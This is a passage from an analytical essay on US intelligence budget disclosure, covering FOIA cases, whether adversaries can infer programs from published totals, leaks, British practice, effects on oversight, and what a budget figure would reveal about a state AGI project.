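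In 2006 Aftergood won another case, over budget files from the National Reconnaissance Office, and again the judge did not rule on whether disclosure would do harm. The agency had claimed a special exemption for operational files. UPI (2006) reported that Judge Reggie Walton rejected the claim because the files had circulated outside the agency. He did not decide whether budget files could count as operational.

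### What only a statute could change

In February 2007, the Congressional Research Service told Congress that a court was unlikely to find that the Constitution required publication of the intelligence total. By then, the only realistic hopes for supporters of disclosure were a voluntary release or a new law. A voluntary release did not guarantee future ones, since Tenet had stopped after two years and a judge had deferred to his reasons.

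Burger had said that Congress could require whatever accounting it wanted, so it did not have to persuade a judge that publication was safe. Congress used that power when it passed section 601 six months later. An official's prediction of harm was then no longer enough to keep the annual NIP total secret unless the president used the waiver.

But Congress did not create the right to sue that Burger had said was possible. If a president ignored the deadline without signing a waiver, a citizen who sued to enforce section 601 might face the same standing objection as Richardson. A FOIA request for the missing figure would probably be stronger than Aftergood's earlier requests, because the government would have to explain how a general duty to protect sources and methods could override a specific order to publish it.

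## Can an adversary work back from the total to a program?

The judges who ruled for the CIA did not have to decide whether Tenet's predictions were correct. Judge Hogan accepted, because nobody had disproved it, that repeated totals could expose where Congress hides intelligence money. In 1999 there were only two totals to test the idea on. The government has since published the amount appropriated for national intelligence for every year from 2007 to 2025.

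An analyst cannot work out a program's cost from one total alone, because the total is one equation with many unknowns. If two programs together cost $10 billion, either could cost anything from nothing to $10 billion, and a third program makes the problem harder. The analyst needs more equations, which later totals supply, or outside knowledge that removes some of the unknowns.

### An illustration with twenty budget lines

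The numbers in this example are invented, and they favor the analyst. Suppose a foreign analyst has a list of 20 lines in the public budget that might contain intelligence money, and that the following is true:

- Every hiding place is on the list.
- Each line is either all intelligence money or contains none.
- The money stays in the same lines every year.
- The amounts in the lines change independently of one another.

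Each of the 20 lines is either in the hidden budget or out of it, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If their sums range from zero to $50 billion and the government rounds its totals to the nearest $0.1 billion, it could publish about 500 different totals. Each published total therefore rules out all but about one in 500 of the wrong combinations.

| Totals published | Combinations that fit by chance, on average |
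|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 |
| One | About 2,100 |
| Two | About 4 |
| Three | About 0.01 |

More combinations add up to $25 billion than to $5 billion, so a total near the middle of the range would leave several thousand possible combinations after the first year. But by the third year the right combination would almost certainly be the only one left.

Under these assumptions Tenet was right, and a longer list of lines would not protect the secret for long. Adding nine lines multiplies the number of combinations by 512, but one more total cancels that increase. Five totals would be enough for 40 lines, and 19 could in principle be enough for about 160. The argument therefore depends on whether the assumptions are realistic.

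If the list leaves out even one hiding place, the analyst won't be testing the true combination. After two totals, about four combinations would still fit, all of them wrong. After three, probably none would fit, so the analyst would learn that the list was faulty but not what was missing. An analyst who looked only at the regular appropriations acts would also miss the supplemental money included in the published totals.

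The assumption that each line is all intelligence or none is even less realistic. Congress traditionally hid the CIA's money by enlarging other agencies' appropriations, so a line could contain both intelligence and other spending. If the intelligence share of each line could be any multiple of 10 percent, 20 lines would allow nearly 700 billion billion combinations. Eight totals could still identify the right one if the shares never changed. If they changed every year, each new total would add 20 unknowns but only one equation, so the analyst would have more left to work out after every release.

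Moving the money has a similar effect. If officials moved at most one line into or out of the hidden budget each year, the analyst would need four totals instead of three. If they could move up to three lines, there would be 1,351 possible changes a year. Each new total would rule out all but one in 500 of the possible histories of changes, so the number remaining would grow with each release. Congress and the president's budget office choose where the money is hidden, so they can move lines whenever they like.

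Budget lines also tend to rise and fall together. If every line grew by 3 percent, nearly all the combinations that fit the first total would also fit the second. If the lines moved together less closely, this would only slow the analyst down. For example, if the combinations that fit the first total differed by no more than $2 billion in the second year, about 100 would remain after two totals and five after three.

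Tenet's method is therefore mathematically sound, but it fails if the lines are mixed and the mixture changes, or if officials move the money often enough. An analyst who succeeded would learn only which budget lines contain the money. Tenet wanted to protect that information, but it doesn't show what the money buys.

### When a spy supplies the other pieces

An analyst with stolen information, as in Tenet's jigsaw argument, can infer more from the total. If a spy has supplied the cost of every program but one, the analyst can subtract those costs from the total to find the last one. Tenet told the court that universities widely taught the skills needed to analyze the cost of government programs.

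Subtraction is very sensitive to errors, though. Suppose a foreign service knows of 50 programs costing $1.4 billion each, and its estimates of their costs are typically off by 5 percent. If the errors are independent, the combined error will typically be about $0.5 billion, so a missing program that cost $200 million would be too small to detect. If the service has underestimated every cost by 5 percent, it will wrongly attribute $3.5 billion to unknown programs.

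The total is also a less reliable border for Tenet's jigsaw puzzle than it seems. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024) notes that some intelligence spending falls outside both the national and military programs. The Department of Homeland Security has a small intelligence program, and the MIP does not pay for Reaper drones or AWACS radar planes, because their main purpose is not intelligence. In 1977 Stansfield Turner told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that, taken to the extreme, one might call a corporal on lookout duty with binoculars an intelligence collector. A foreign service can therefore have every amount right and still get the wrong remainder because it counts different programs as intelligence.

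Subtraction works best for an intelligence service that already knows nearly everything. It would learn something from an official total, but it would have much less left to learn than Tenet's argument suggests.

### Nineteen years of totals

These are the amounts appropriated, in billions of dollars, from the ODNI's budget table, except for 2026. The 2026 MIP figure comes from Newsroom America's report of October 30, 2026. The NIP appropriation was due to be disclosed by the same day, but the 2026 NIP entry is the amount requested, so the last row has no combined total.

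| Fiscal year | NIP | Change | MIP | Change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 43.5 | | 20.0 | | 63.5 |
| 2008 | 47.5 | +4.0 | 22.9 | +2.9 | 70.4 |
| 2009 | 49.8 | +2.3 | 26.4 | +3.5 | 76.2 |
| 2010 | 53.1 | +3.3 | 27.0 | +0.6 | 80.1 |
| 2011 | 54.6 | +1.5 | 24.0 | −3.0 | 78.6 |
| 2012 | 53.9 | −0.7 | 21.5 | −2.5 | 75.4 |
| 2013 | 49.0 | −4.9 | 18.6 | −2.9 | 67.6 |
| 2014 | 50.5 | +1.5 | 17.4 | −1.2 | 67.9 |
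| 2015 | 50.3 | −0.2 | 16.5 | −0.9 | 66.8 |
| 2016 | 53.0 | +2.7 | 17.7 | +1.2 | 70.7 |
| 2017 | 54.6 | +1.6 | 18.4 | +0.7 | 73.0 |
| 2018 | 59.4 | +4.8 | 22.1 | +3.7 | 81.5 |
| 2019 | 60.2 | +0.8 | 21.5 | −0.6 | 81.7 |
| 2020 | 62.7 | +2.5 | 23.1 | +1.6 | 85.8 |
| 2021 | 60.8 | −1.9 | 23.3 | +0.2 | 84.1 |
| 2022 | 65.7 | +4.9 | 24.1 | +0.8 | 89.8 |
| 2023 | 71.7 | +6.0 | 27.9 | +3.8 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | +4.8 | 29.8 | +1.9 | 106.3 |
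| 2025 | 73.3 | −3.2 | 27.8 | −2.0 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 81.9 requested | | 30.9 | +3.1 | |

The NIP's median annual change, ignoring direction, was $2.6 billion, and the MIP's was $1.9 billion. To detect a new program from the totals, an adversary would have to distinguish its spending from these ordinary changes.

The NIP rose by an average of $1.7 billion a year. In an otherwise average year, a new program would have to add about $4.3 billion to match the largest rise in the series, in 2023. It would have to add about $6 billion for the rise to be more than two standard deviations from the average, a common statistical test for an unusual change. Few programs cost nearly that much in their first year. One that grew evenly to $6 billion a year over six years would add only $1 billion each year, less than the NIP's usual annual change.

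An analyst can do better than this by predicting how the total would ordinarily change. The Congressional Research Service found that intelligence spending has stayed at about 11 percent of defense spending. From 2009 to 2023, the combined intelligence total was always within $2.4 billion of 11 percent of the defense budget, and in most years it was within $1 billion. An analyst who used this rule might notice an unexplained change of $2.5 billion or $3 billion.

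Given the rule, a new total also adds little to what outsiders can already infer from the defense budget. They could calculate the 11 percent only because the government had published the totals, but Admiral Inman had already publicly suggested in 1991 that intelligence should be about 10 percent of the defense effort.

Inflation also complicates the trend. The published combined total rose by nearly $20 billion between 2010 and 2023, but its buying power fell. In 2025 dollars, it went from $110.5 billion to $104.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

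Some evidence about trends predates 2007. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in 1977 that most of its witnesses thought there were "simply too many variables involved" for anyone to find the cause of a change in the total. The committee also said that no witness had testified that a single figure would damage national security. That summary was generous, because Helms had said he would find the Soviet figure very helpful. Turner's statement that the budget had no conspicuous bumps covered only the previous ten years.

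In 1993 the House Appropriations Committee published a graph of national intelligence spending from 1965 to 1994, adjusted for inflation but without dollar amounts. The Congressional Research Service, which reprints it, describes a steady fall from about 1971 to 1980, a recovery to roughly the 1968 level by about 1983, and little change from 1985 on. Defense spending followed much the same course. Congress had already published a three-decade trend when Tenet refused to release a third total because it might reveal one. The graph was much less precise than a series of exact totals, but a reader with an official figure for any one of those years could have estimated all the others.

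### What caused the largest changes

The NIP fell most in 2013, by $4.9 billion. That year's automatic cuts, which were public, account for $3.7 billion of the fall. They took 7 percent of the NIP but only 3 percent of the MIP, and the totals do not show why.

The fall in 2025 is a better test because officials did not explain it. The NIP fell by $3.2 billion and the MIP by $2.0 billion. A foreign analyst might have concluded that the United States had canceled a satellite or scaled back the CIA's operations.

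The budget requests suggest a more ordinary explanation. The president asked for $72.4 billion for the NIP for 2024 and $73.4 billion for 2025. Congress provided $4.1 billion more than the request in 2024 and $0.1 billion less in 2025. The total therefore fell because Congress did not repeat the extra money it had added in 2024.

Some of that extra money may have been supplemental, but the 2025 total also included supplemental funding, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The stopgap law that funded the military throughout fiscal 2025 probably also held spending down. These figures don't show which programs received the extra money in 2024 or lost it in 2025.

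Even the direction of a budget change can mislead an adversary. In 2014 the NIP rose by $1.5 billion while the MIP fell by $1.2 billion. Congress may have changed its priorities, or officials may have moved a program from one budget to the other.

The president's MIP request for fiscal 2027 shows the most conspicuous change so far. At $50.0 billion, it is $16.4 billion more than the 2026 request, and the largest previous increase in the request was $5.4 billion. Tenet thought this kind of jump would lead an adversary to a program. Manchester Times' *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* reported that the Pentagon had not disclosed the cause.

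The same article gives one likely reason, that the request was part of a proposal to raise total defense spending by 44 percent. A 44 percent increase in the MIP request would be $14.8 billion, which leaves $1.6 billion of the rise unexplained. Measured from the 2026 appropriation instead, the MIP would grow by $19.1 billion. A 44 percent increase would account for $13.6 billion of that and leave $5.5 billion. Even if the MIP grew in proportion to defense spending, a single secret program could account for much of the increase. An adversary can't tell from the total whether the money was spread evenly or concentrated in one program.

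An adversary could find more specific clues elsewhere. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Poised for 80 Percent Funding Boost in 2027 Budget* reported that the Space Force wanted $71 billion for 2027, including more than $40 billion for research and development and $19 billion for procurement. An analyst might guess that some of the MIP increase was for surveillance satellites, but would base that guess mainly on the Space Force's public accounts. The jump in the MIP might make the analyst more confident in it.

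The ODNI gave the NIP request as $81.9 billion for both 2026 and 2027. The repeated figure is probably not a copying error, though it looks like one. The ODNI released the 2026 figure on June 4, 2025, in *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025), and the 2027 figure on April 21, 2026. More than three months later, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) repeated the 2027 figure without a correction. The committee was quoting the DNI's announcement, so this is not independent confirmation, but its members and staff work with the classified amounts and had good reason to notice a mistake.

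Even with an unchanged request, the administration could have ended one national program and started another at the same cost, and the NIP total would not have revealed either change.

### What accidents and leaks revealed

The government has also lost control of its intelligence budget figures several times, so we can compare what a total reveals with what a breakdown reveals.

In 1994, House appropriators accidentally disclosed intelligence budget figures by printing them in a hearing record. That November, the *New York Times* put the total at about $28 billion. The record also showed $3.1 billion for the CIA, which nobody could have calculated from the total.

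In his 2003 declaration, Tenet discussed his own releases of the 1997 and 1998 totals at length, but he did not mention the 1994 disclosure or name any program that any of the three disclosures had damaged. He may have done so in his classified declaration. Still, a public example of harm from the 1994 disclosure would have helped his case, and publicly he offered only predictions.

In 2005 Mary Margaret Graham, a deputy director of national intelligence, let slip at a conference in San Antonio that the annual intelligence budget was $44 billion. The DNI later declassified the national total for fiscal 2005, which the Congressional Research Service gives as $39.8 billion. Graham may have been using a different year or definition. A foreign service that took her number as the 2005 national total would have been wrong by more than $4 billion, so the incident supports Tenet's view that an official,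 clearly defined figure is more useful to an adversary than the figures already in circulation.

The 2013 leak was far more serious. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave the *Washington Post* the classified summary of the NIP request for fiscal 2013, and the newspaper published parts of it on August 29. The government had already disclosed the $52.6 billion total of the request, but not how it was divided among agencies, which included $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA and $10.3 billion for the National Reconnaissance Office. The document also described the agencies' goals, successes and failures, and the *Post* withheld much of it after officials raised concerns about sources and methods.

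By then the government had published six annual NIP appropriations and three requests. Outsiders still seem to have been unable to work back from these totals to even a rough idea of how much went to the largest agencies. The *Post* reported that the CIA's share was far above outside estimates. Many people had assumed that the NSA was the most expensive agency, but the CIA was asking for about a third more than the NSA.

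This is the best available evidence that totals don't reveal their parts, but it concerns researchers who relied mostly on public information. A foreign intelligence service with spies might have made better estimates and would have had no reason to publish them.

The leak also shows how large a program would have to be to stand out in the total. One that added $4.3 billion in a year would have cost about 40 percent as much as the entire NSA budget.

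The leaked breakdown also makes later totals more useful to an adversary. The CIA accounted for 28 percent of the 2013 request, and the same share of the 2025 appropriation would be about $20.5 billion. Without the published total, a foreign analyst would find it harder to update the old figure. This supports Tenet's general point that a harmless number can become more useful when combined with a secret. But the estimate assumes that the CIA's share has not changed in 12 years, and an analyst cannot tell from the total whether it has.

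Officials treated the breakdown as secret even after a newspaper had published it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trends in Intelligence Spending, and More from CRS* quotes the Congressional Research Service as saying it could not discuss the details because the document was still classified.

### Evidence of harm since 2007

No president or intelligence chief seems to have publicly identified damage from any total released since 2007. In 2008 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had also published their intelligence budgets for years without adverse effects. The Federation had no access to those countries' secret assessments, so it could say only that no harm had become public.

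That is weaker evidence than it sounds. A foreign service that used a total to find a program would try to hide its success. If the program then stopped producing good intelligence, US officials might blame a spy, a technical fault or a change in the target's behavior. If they traced the loss to the budget total, they would probably classify the finding.

The record of 19 annual releases without publicly known damage makes frequent harm unlikely, but it cannot rule out an occasional serious loss. Suppose each release had the same chance of causing damage, and all damage became public. If that chance were 15 percent, there would be roughly a one in 20 chance of getting through all 19 releases without any, so the record would be very surprising only if the chance were above about 15 percent. If only half of the damage became public, the chance could be nearly 30 percent a year.

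The actions of people with access to the secret evidence are more informative. Congress extended the disclosure rule in 2010, after three annual releases. No president used the waiver to withhold an NIP appropriation for any fiscal year through 2025.

The Pentagon's behavior is stronger evidence, because no law requires it to publish the MIP total, and it could stop without a waiver or any explanation. It published a request that had risen by 49 percent, and the Department of War said it had determined that the release "does not jeopardize any classified activities." The department repeated this formula in October with the 2026 appropriation, so it may not reflect a careful new assessment each time. Still, the total that the Pentagon volunteered in 2026 had changed more than ever before, whereas Tenet was willing to release a second total in 1998 only because it had barely changed.

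These officials may also be tolerating some harm. A president who used the waiver would draw attention to that year's budget, and might prefer a small intelligence loss. Since the 2013 leak, any damage from the totals would also be hard to separate from the much greater damage a detailed breakdown could do.

Officials still defend keeping everything below the totals secret. In its 2026 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence proposed requiring the executive branch to use secure systems to budget, spend and account for the NIP's money. The proposal would protect the detailed records from which an adversary could identify a program.

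The government has also not published totals for fiscal 1999 through 2004, which include the expansion after the September 11 attacks, when a total might have revealed the most. The combined total for 1998 was $26.7 billion, and by 2005 the national program alone reached $39.8 billion. The successful releases since 2007 began after that growth, so they are better evidence about a large, established budget than about one growing quickly because of a few new programs.

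## Whether one published figure led to others, and what it did for oversight

R. James Woolsey predicted that publishing the total would force the release of more detailed figures. Reformers hoped it would make the intelligence agencies more accountable for their spending. Neither has happened much, though the evidence is weaker on accountability because nobody can know what Congress would have spent if the total had stayed secret.

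### More totals and no breakdown

Publishing one figure led to others. After the government first published the NIP appropriation in 2007, it began publishing three more figures every year.

| First released | Figure | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2007 | NIP appropriation | Yes |
| Late 2010 | MIP appropriation | No |
| February 2011 | NIP request | Yes, since October 2010 |
| February 2012 | MIP request | No |

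Officials also released totals for some earlier years. The Pentagon released its 2010 total first and then its totals for 2007 to 2009, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By June 2015 the DNI had released the national totals for 2005 and 2006 (Federation of American Scientists, 2015). The 2006 figure, which the DNI's office had refused to release in 2008, was $40.9 billion.

All of these figures are totals, not the program details that Woolsey expected, and public debate did not force their release. Congress required only one of the later figures, the NIP request, which the Aspin-Brown Commission had wanted published since 1996. The Pentagon volunteered both of its figures. In 2014 the White House presented its publication of the NIP request as a sign of its "commitment to transparency," but the Federation of American Scientists' *Some Legislators Seek More Intelligence Budget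 Disclosure* pointed out that the law required it. By then officials apparently thought that publishing a total made them look good.

The published requests were not always complete. In March 2014 the president requested $45.6 billion for the NIP and $13.3 billion for the MIP for fiscal 2015. These "base" figures left out money for wars overseas, which the administration planned to request later. The ODNI now lists the 2015 requests as $50.4 billion and $16.6 billion, so the figures available for debate that March left out about 12 percent of the total.

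The omission can still mislead people. The ODNI's table gives the 2014 MIP request as $14.6 billion, the same as the base figure, and the appropriation as $17.4 billion. The appropriation probably includes war funding that the request figure leaves out, but the table makes it look as if Congress gave military intelligence 19 percent more than the president wanted.

### Agency totals

When the government announces these budget totals, it now also refuses to disclose more. When the ODNI released the NIP request in April 2026, it said there would be "no other disclosures of currently classified NIP budget information," except for appropriations that are already unclassified. It had used nearly the same wording six months earlier. The Department of War says of its own program, "No other MIP budget figures or program details will be released."

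The intelligence committees have taken the same position. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) cites the published NIP request, then says that classification "precludes any further disclosure, including by the Committee." Here, publishing the total did not lead the committee to release further details.

Some members of Congress did demand more figures. In January 2014 Representative Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Intelligence Budget Transparency Act, which would have made the president publish a figure for each agency. ProPublica lists 61 cosponsors, 39 Democrats and 22 Republicans. Republicans had not been known for supporting such disclosure, apart from Senator Arlen Specter, who once wanted to publish the National Reconnaissance Office's total. In February, 62 members wrote to President Obama asking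 him to release the agency figures himself.

The bill went further than the 9/11 Commission, which had recommended publishing the amounts appropriated to each agency. The bill covered each agency's request for the coming year and an estimate of its needs in each of the following four years. A foreign intelligence service would have seen years in advance which agencies the president planned to expand. The House sent the bill to its Budget Committee, which took no further action.

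Supporters tried again several times. In 2015 Senator Ron Wyden's office announced House and Senate versions and tied them to the commission's recommendation (*Wyden, Welch, Lummis Introduce Legislation to Require Transparency in Intelligence Budgets*). In March 2018 Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and the Republican Rand Paul introduced another in the Senate, with Peter Welch and Jim Sensenbrenner as the House sponsors, according to The Hill's *Lawmakers renew call for end to 'black budget' secrecy*. Welch and Sensenbrenner introduced the latest bill covered here, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2735* (2019), with no other sponsors at the time. It also stopped at the Budget Committee, according to LegiScan's *Intelligence Budget Transparency Act of 2019*.

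People did ask for more figures, as Woolsey had predicted, but the published total may not have prompted them. Lummis introduced the first of these bills less than five months after the *Washington Post* printed the largest agencies' budget requests, which Snowden had leaked, and more than six years after the first NIP release. Congress did not require the president to publish new agency figures, even after the leaked ones had appeared in newspapers.

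The bills' opponents had a better argument than opponents of publishing the total did. Foreign governments could learn US priorities from agency figures, as Countable's *Should the Presidential Budget Include the Total Amount Requested by Each Intel Agency?* summarized it. Stansfield Turner made much the same point in 1977. Paul replied, correctly, that the military publishes budget information without harming security, but an enemy cannot learn from a published navy budget whether intercepted calls or satellites are the greater threat.

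Congress also never created the separate intelligence appropriation that the commission wanted. In October 2004 the Senate resolved to set up an intelligence subcommittee within its Appropriations Committee, but the committee never did. The House created a panel in 2007 to study intelligence spending and make recommendations, and abolished it four years later. The Senate's defense appropriations bill for fiscal 2027 still funds the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies together.

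Supporters of disclosure made a similar prediction to Woolsey's. On the day of the first release in 2007, Steven Aftergood wrote for the Federation of American Scientists that it might bring "some positive instability" to the classification system, because people would ask what else officials were wrongly withholding. People did ask, but officials released little more about intelligence budgets.

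### The satellite agency's budget book

The most direct attempt to get budget details beyond the totals began before section 601 existed. In March 2005 Aftergood asked the National Reconnaissance Office, the satellite agency, for the unclassified parts of its fiscal 2006 budget justification book. The agency refused even to look through the book. A special law allowed it to exempt from FOIA searches its "operational files," which document how it collects intelligence by technical means. In 2003 it had added its budget records to an internal list of such files.

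In *Aftergood v. National Reconnaissance Office*, Walton (2006) was unimpressed by the list, which seemed broad enough to cover the vast majority of the agency's files. But he decided the case on a narrower point, the law's exception for records that the agency had sent to files outside the exemption. The agency had said under oath that the book went to the DNI for inclusion in the president's budget, and it did not claim that that budget was an operational file. On July 24 Walton ordered the agency to review the book and release whatever FOIA required, without ruling on which parts it had to release.

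Walton also rejected one of Aftergood's other arguments because the agency swore that the book described methods of collecting intelligence but contained no intelligence itself. Only someone who had read the classified book could contradict that, so almost any outsider would face the same problem. Walton thought this was hard to reconcile with the purpose of FOIA, but said that only Congress could change it.

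The Federation of American Scientists reported that the agency then released a 582-page document with almost everything blacked out except a few narrative passages. The ruling was valuable mainly because it stopped the exemption from being used more widely. UPI noted that the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had similar exemptions, though none had used theirs for budget records. If they had all followed the satellite agency's example, no one could have used FOIA to obtain even the unclassified parts of their budget books.

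Later requests had similar results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released heavily redacted books for fiscal 2012 and 2013, according to a post by Aftergood reprinted by the research blog beSpacific. The satellite agency withheld more than 90 percent of its 534-page book for 2014, according to beSpacific. The Black Vault, a website that collects government records through FOIA requests, asked for the satellite agency's 2015–2016 book. The agency denied the request in full and rejected an appeal.

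The uncensored passages describe what the agencies do and how well they think they do it. In its 2014 book, for example, the satellite agency said it had cut the time between collecting data and getting it to analysts by 88 percent. Tenet had argued in 2003 that officials could discuss purposes in public only because the amounts, including the total, were secret. The total had been public for years when these later books came out, and officials could still release some of the purposes. To do so, they needed to withhold the program figures but not the total.

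### Three decades of a British total

Britain has published its intelligence total since 1994, longer than the United States has. John Major's government announced in 1993 that it would combine the budgets of the country's three agencies into a single item, now called the Single Intelligence Account. The account pays for MI5, which handles domestic security; the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which spies abroad; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. Parliament votes on it separately from defense, which is close to the separate appropriation that the 9/11 Commission recommended.

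Some details followed. The agencies publish a combined financial statement, and the annual reports of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee have given staff numbers for each agency. But the committee usually prints asterisks in place of an agency's budget, so after three decades the public still can't see how much of the money MI6 gets. The published figure also leaves out Defence Intelligence, which the Ministry of Defence pays for separately.

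The British experience supports Turner's belief that officials could publish a total and still refuse a breakdown. It also shows that the most useful information may come from audits instead. In 2003 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, published a report on GCHQ's move to a new headquarters. The cost of moving its computer systems had risen from an early estimate of £41 million to more than £300 million. The auditors found this increase in the project's accounts, and nobody could have found it from the annual total.

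### Who used the American total

Journalists report the American totals every year but can rarely explain them. When the MIP request rose 49 percent in 2026, the Manchester Times wrote that taxpayers had "no visibility" into the cause. Turner had thought a 30 percent rise would call for an explanation, but when the Pentagon announced this larger one, it said only that the request was "aligned to strategic priorities of the Secretary of War."

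This is still better than in 1998, when Tenet withheld the new total and the public could not be sure that spending had risen. In 2026 the public knew the exact size of the increase, but neither the law nor Pentagon practice required anyone to explain it.

The Congressional Research Service has probably made the most careful use of the figures. It has calculated intelligence's share of defense spending and adjusted the totals for inflation. In 2025 it found that the two requests for fiscal 2026 totaled $115.5 billion, $9.2 billion more than Congress had appropriated for 2024. Members and their staff can quote such comparisons in public, unlike numbers from the classified annex.

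There is less sign that publishing the total led members to study the secret budget more closely, as the Church Committee had hoped. John Conyers complained in 1997 that only four House members had read the figures. In 2014 Welch said that the agencies' budgets were "largely unknown to the Members of Congress who represent them." *Wyden, Paul, Welch, Sensenbrenner Introduce Legislation to Increase Transparency of Intelligence Spending* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2018) quotes him using the same words four years later. Welch's statements are weak evidence, since he was promoting a bill and gave no count of how many colleagues had looked at the budgets, but they don't suggest any improvement.

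Congress does most of its detailed work on intelligence without the public total. The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2026 would have limited the size of the DNI's staff and required an estimate of the cost of bringing secure facilities up to standard. It also called for inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to review the oversight of the most restricted secret programs. The public could read and criticize these proposals, but the budget amounts were in a secret schedule, which the committee said has "the legal status of public law."

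### The effect on spending

The intelligence budget grew after the government began publishing the total, although James Schlesinger had feared that publication would invite deep cuts and Senator Howard Metzenbaum had hoped it would lead to some. The NIP grew by about a quarter in the first four years, and the combined total rose by 59 percent between fiscal 2007 and 2025, without adjusting for inflation.

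Comparing requests with appropriations is a better test of whether Congress used the total as a target. Presidents published an NIP request for every year from 2012 to 2025. Congress provided less than the request in nine of them, counting the automatic cuts of 2013, and more in the other five. Apart from 2013, the largest shortfall was in 2014, at $1.7 billion, or about 3 percent. Over the 14 years, the NIP received $5.1 billion more than presidents had requested.

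The comparison makes Congress look a little more generous than it was, because the appropriations include supplemental money that may not have been in the original request. The same comparison is impossible for the years of secrecy, when the requests were classified. But Schlesinger predicted that Congress would make large cuts just because the number was public, and it made no such cuts.

A smaller effect could easily go undetected. Intelligence spending has stayed close to 11 percent of defense spending, so most changes in it would probably have happened anyway. An official who expects newspapers to report a large increase might ask for a bit less, and the published figures would not show that. The 2026 request suggests that the prospect of publicity is not much of a restraint, at least when the rest of the defense budget is also growing quickly.

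### Waste, legality and secret programs elsewhere

In 2005, Randy "Duke" Cunningham, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, admitted taking bribes from defense contractors. News stories at the time suggested that secret intelligence budgeting may have made his corruption easier, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The total was still classified then, but publishing it would not have exposed him. The government rounds the figure to the nearest $100 million, and it doesn't separate corrupt spending from honest spending, so an investigator would have needed to see the contracts.

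Readers also can't tell from the total whether the programs it funds are legal. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law the NSA had relied on did not authorize the program. The DNI published six annual totals before Snowden's leak confirmed in 2013 what the NSA was doing. Those totals presumably included the program's cost, but they gave readers no reason to suspect it existed.

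Lummis's complaint in 2014 was about priorities: "Writing checks without any idea of where the money is going is bad policy." The published total cannot show whether Congress is favoring spies over satellites, or whether it has taken money from one agency to rescue another. The agency totals her bill would have disclosed would have answered part of this, but they would not have separated the phone records program from the rest of the NSA.

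Some intelligence spending falls outside both programs, and so does spending on secret weapons, because weapons aren't intelligence. In March 2014 the Daily Beast, a news website, tabulated many of the classified parts of the Pentagon's new request under a headline that called them a $59 billion "black budget." The two base intelligence requests that month came to $58.9 billion. The totals nearly match, but they don't necessarily cover the same spending. A classified missile would count only toward the Daily Beast's total, and the State Department's intelligence bureau only toward the intelligence requests.

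### Moving a billion dollars across the boundary

The line between the NIP and the MIP creates a problem even when officials publish both totals accurately. If a $1 billion satellite program had moved from the NIP to the MIP in fiscal 2025, the NIP total would have been $1 billion lower and the MIP total $1 billion higher, even though the satellites would have collected the same pictures for the same price.

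| Fiscal 2025, $ billions | NIP | MIP | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| After the move | 72.3 | 28.8 | 101.1 |

The program would have a new manager at the Pentagon, and in the Senate the Armed Services Committee would oversee it instead of the Intelligence Committee. The country would be buying no less intelligence, but a reader who saw only the NIP total would think Congress had cut national intelligence by $1 billion.

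Such a move may be made in good faith, because a satellite that serves both the president and field commanders could reasonably be in either program. The NIP's total typically changes by $2.6 billion from year to year, so a $1 billion transfer could account for a good part of a typical year's change.

Publishing the MIP total alongside the NIP's solves this problem, because the combined figure stays the same. It doesn't help if officials stop counting a program as intelligence. A surveillance aircraft that moves from the MIP to the ordinary defense budget disappears from both totals, though it may keep flying the same missions.

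The boundary also offers a way around section 601. An administration that wanted to hide the growth of a national program could move it to the MIP, and the Pentagon could then stop publishing the MIP total. The president would not need to sign a waiver or tell the intelligence committees that disclosure had become dangerous, and the DNI would still publish an accurate NIP figure every October.

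## What a published total would reveal about a state AGI project

A single budget figure for US intelligence reveals little about any one program because it covers 18 organizations that buy many different things. A government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, would be one program and would probably spend most of its money on computer chips. Outsiders know roughly what those chips cost, so a rival who knew the project's budget could estimate how many it had bought. The rival would find it much harder to work out how capable the project's AI systems were.

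### Proposals for a state project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. This was its top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The commission did not set out an investment plan. *IV. The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that Washington officials would take up the idea around 2026 or 2027, and that China would probably have started a formidable effort by then.

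Others want the government to own the companies that already build advanced AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued that oligarchs should not control a technology he compared to a weapon of mass destruction. Some Republicans have shown interest in government stakes, which Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked as hypocrisy. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed any government control. A nationalized company could keep buying chips with its sales revenue, so Congress might appropriate very little for it.

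The US government's nearest current equivalent to a state AGI project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Genesis mainly applies AI to research problems and is not a program to build AGI, despite the talk of superintelligence.

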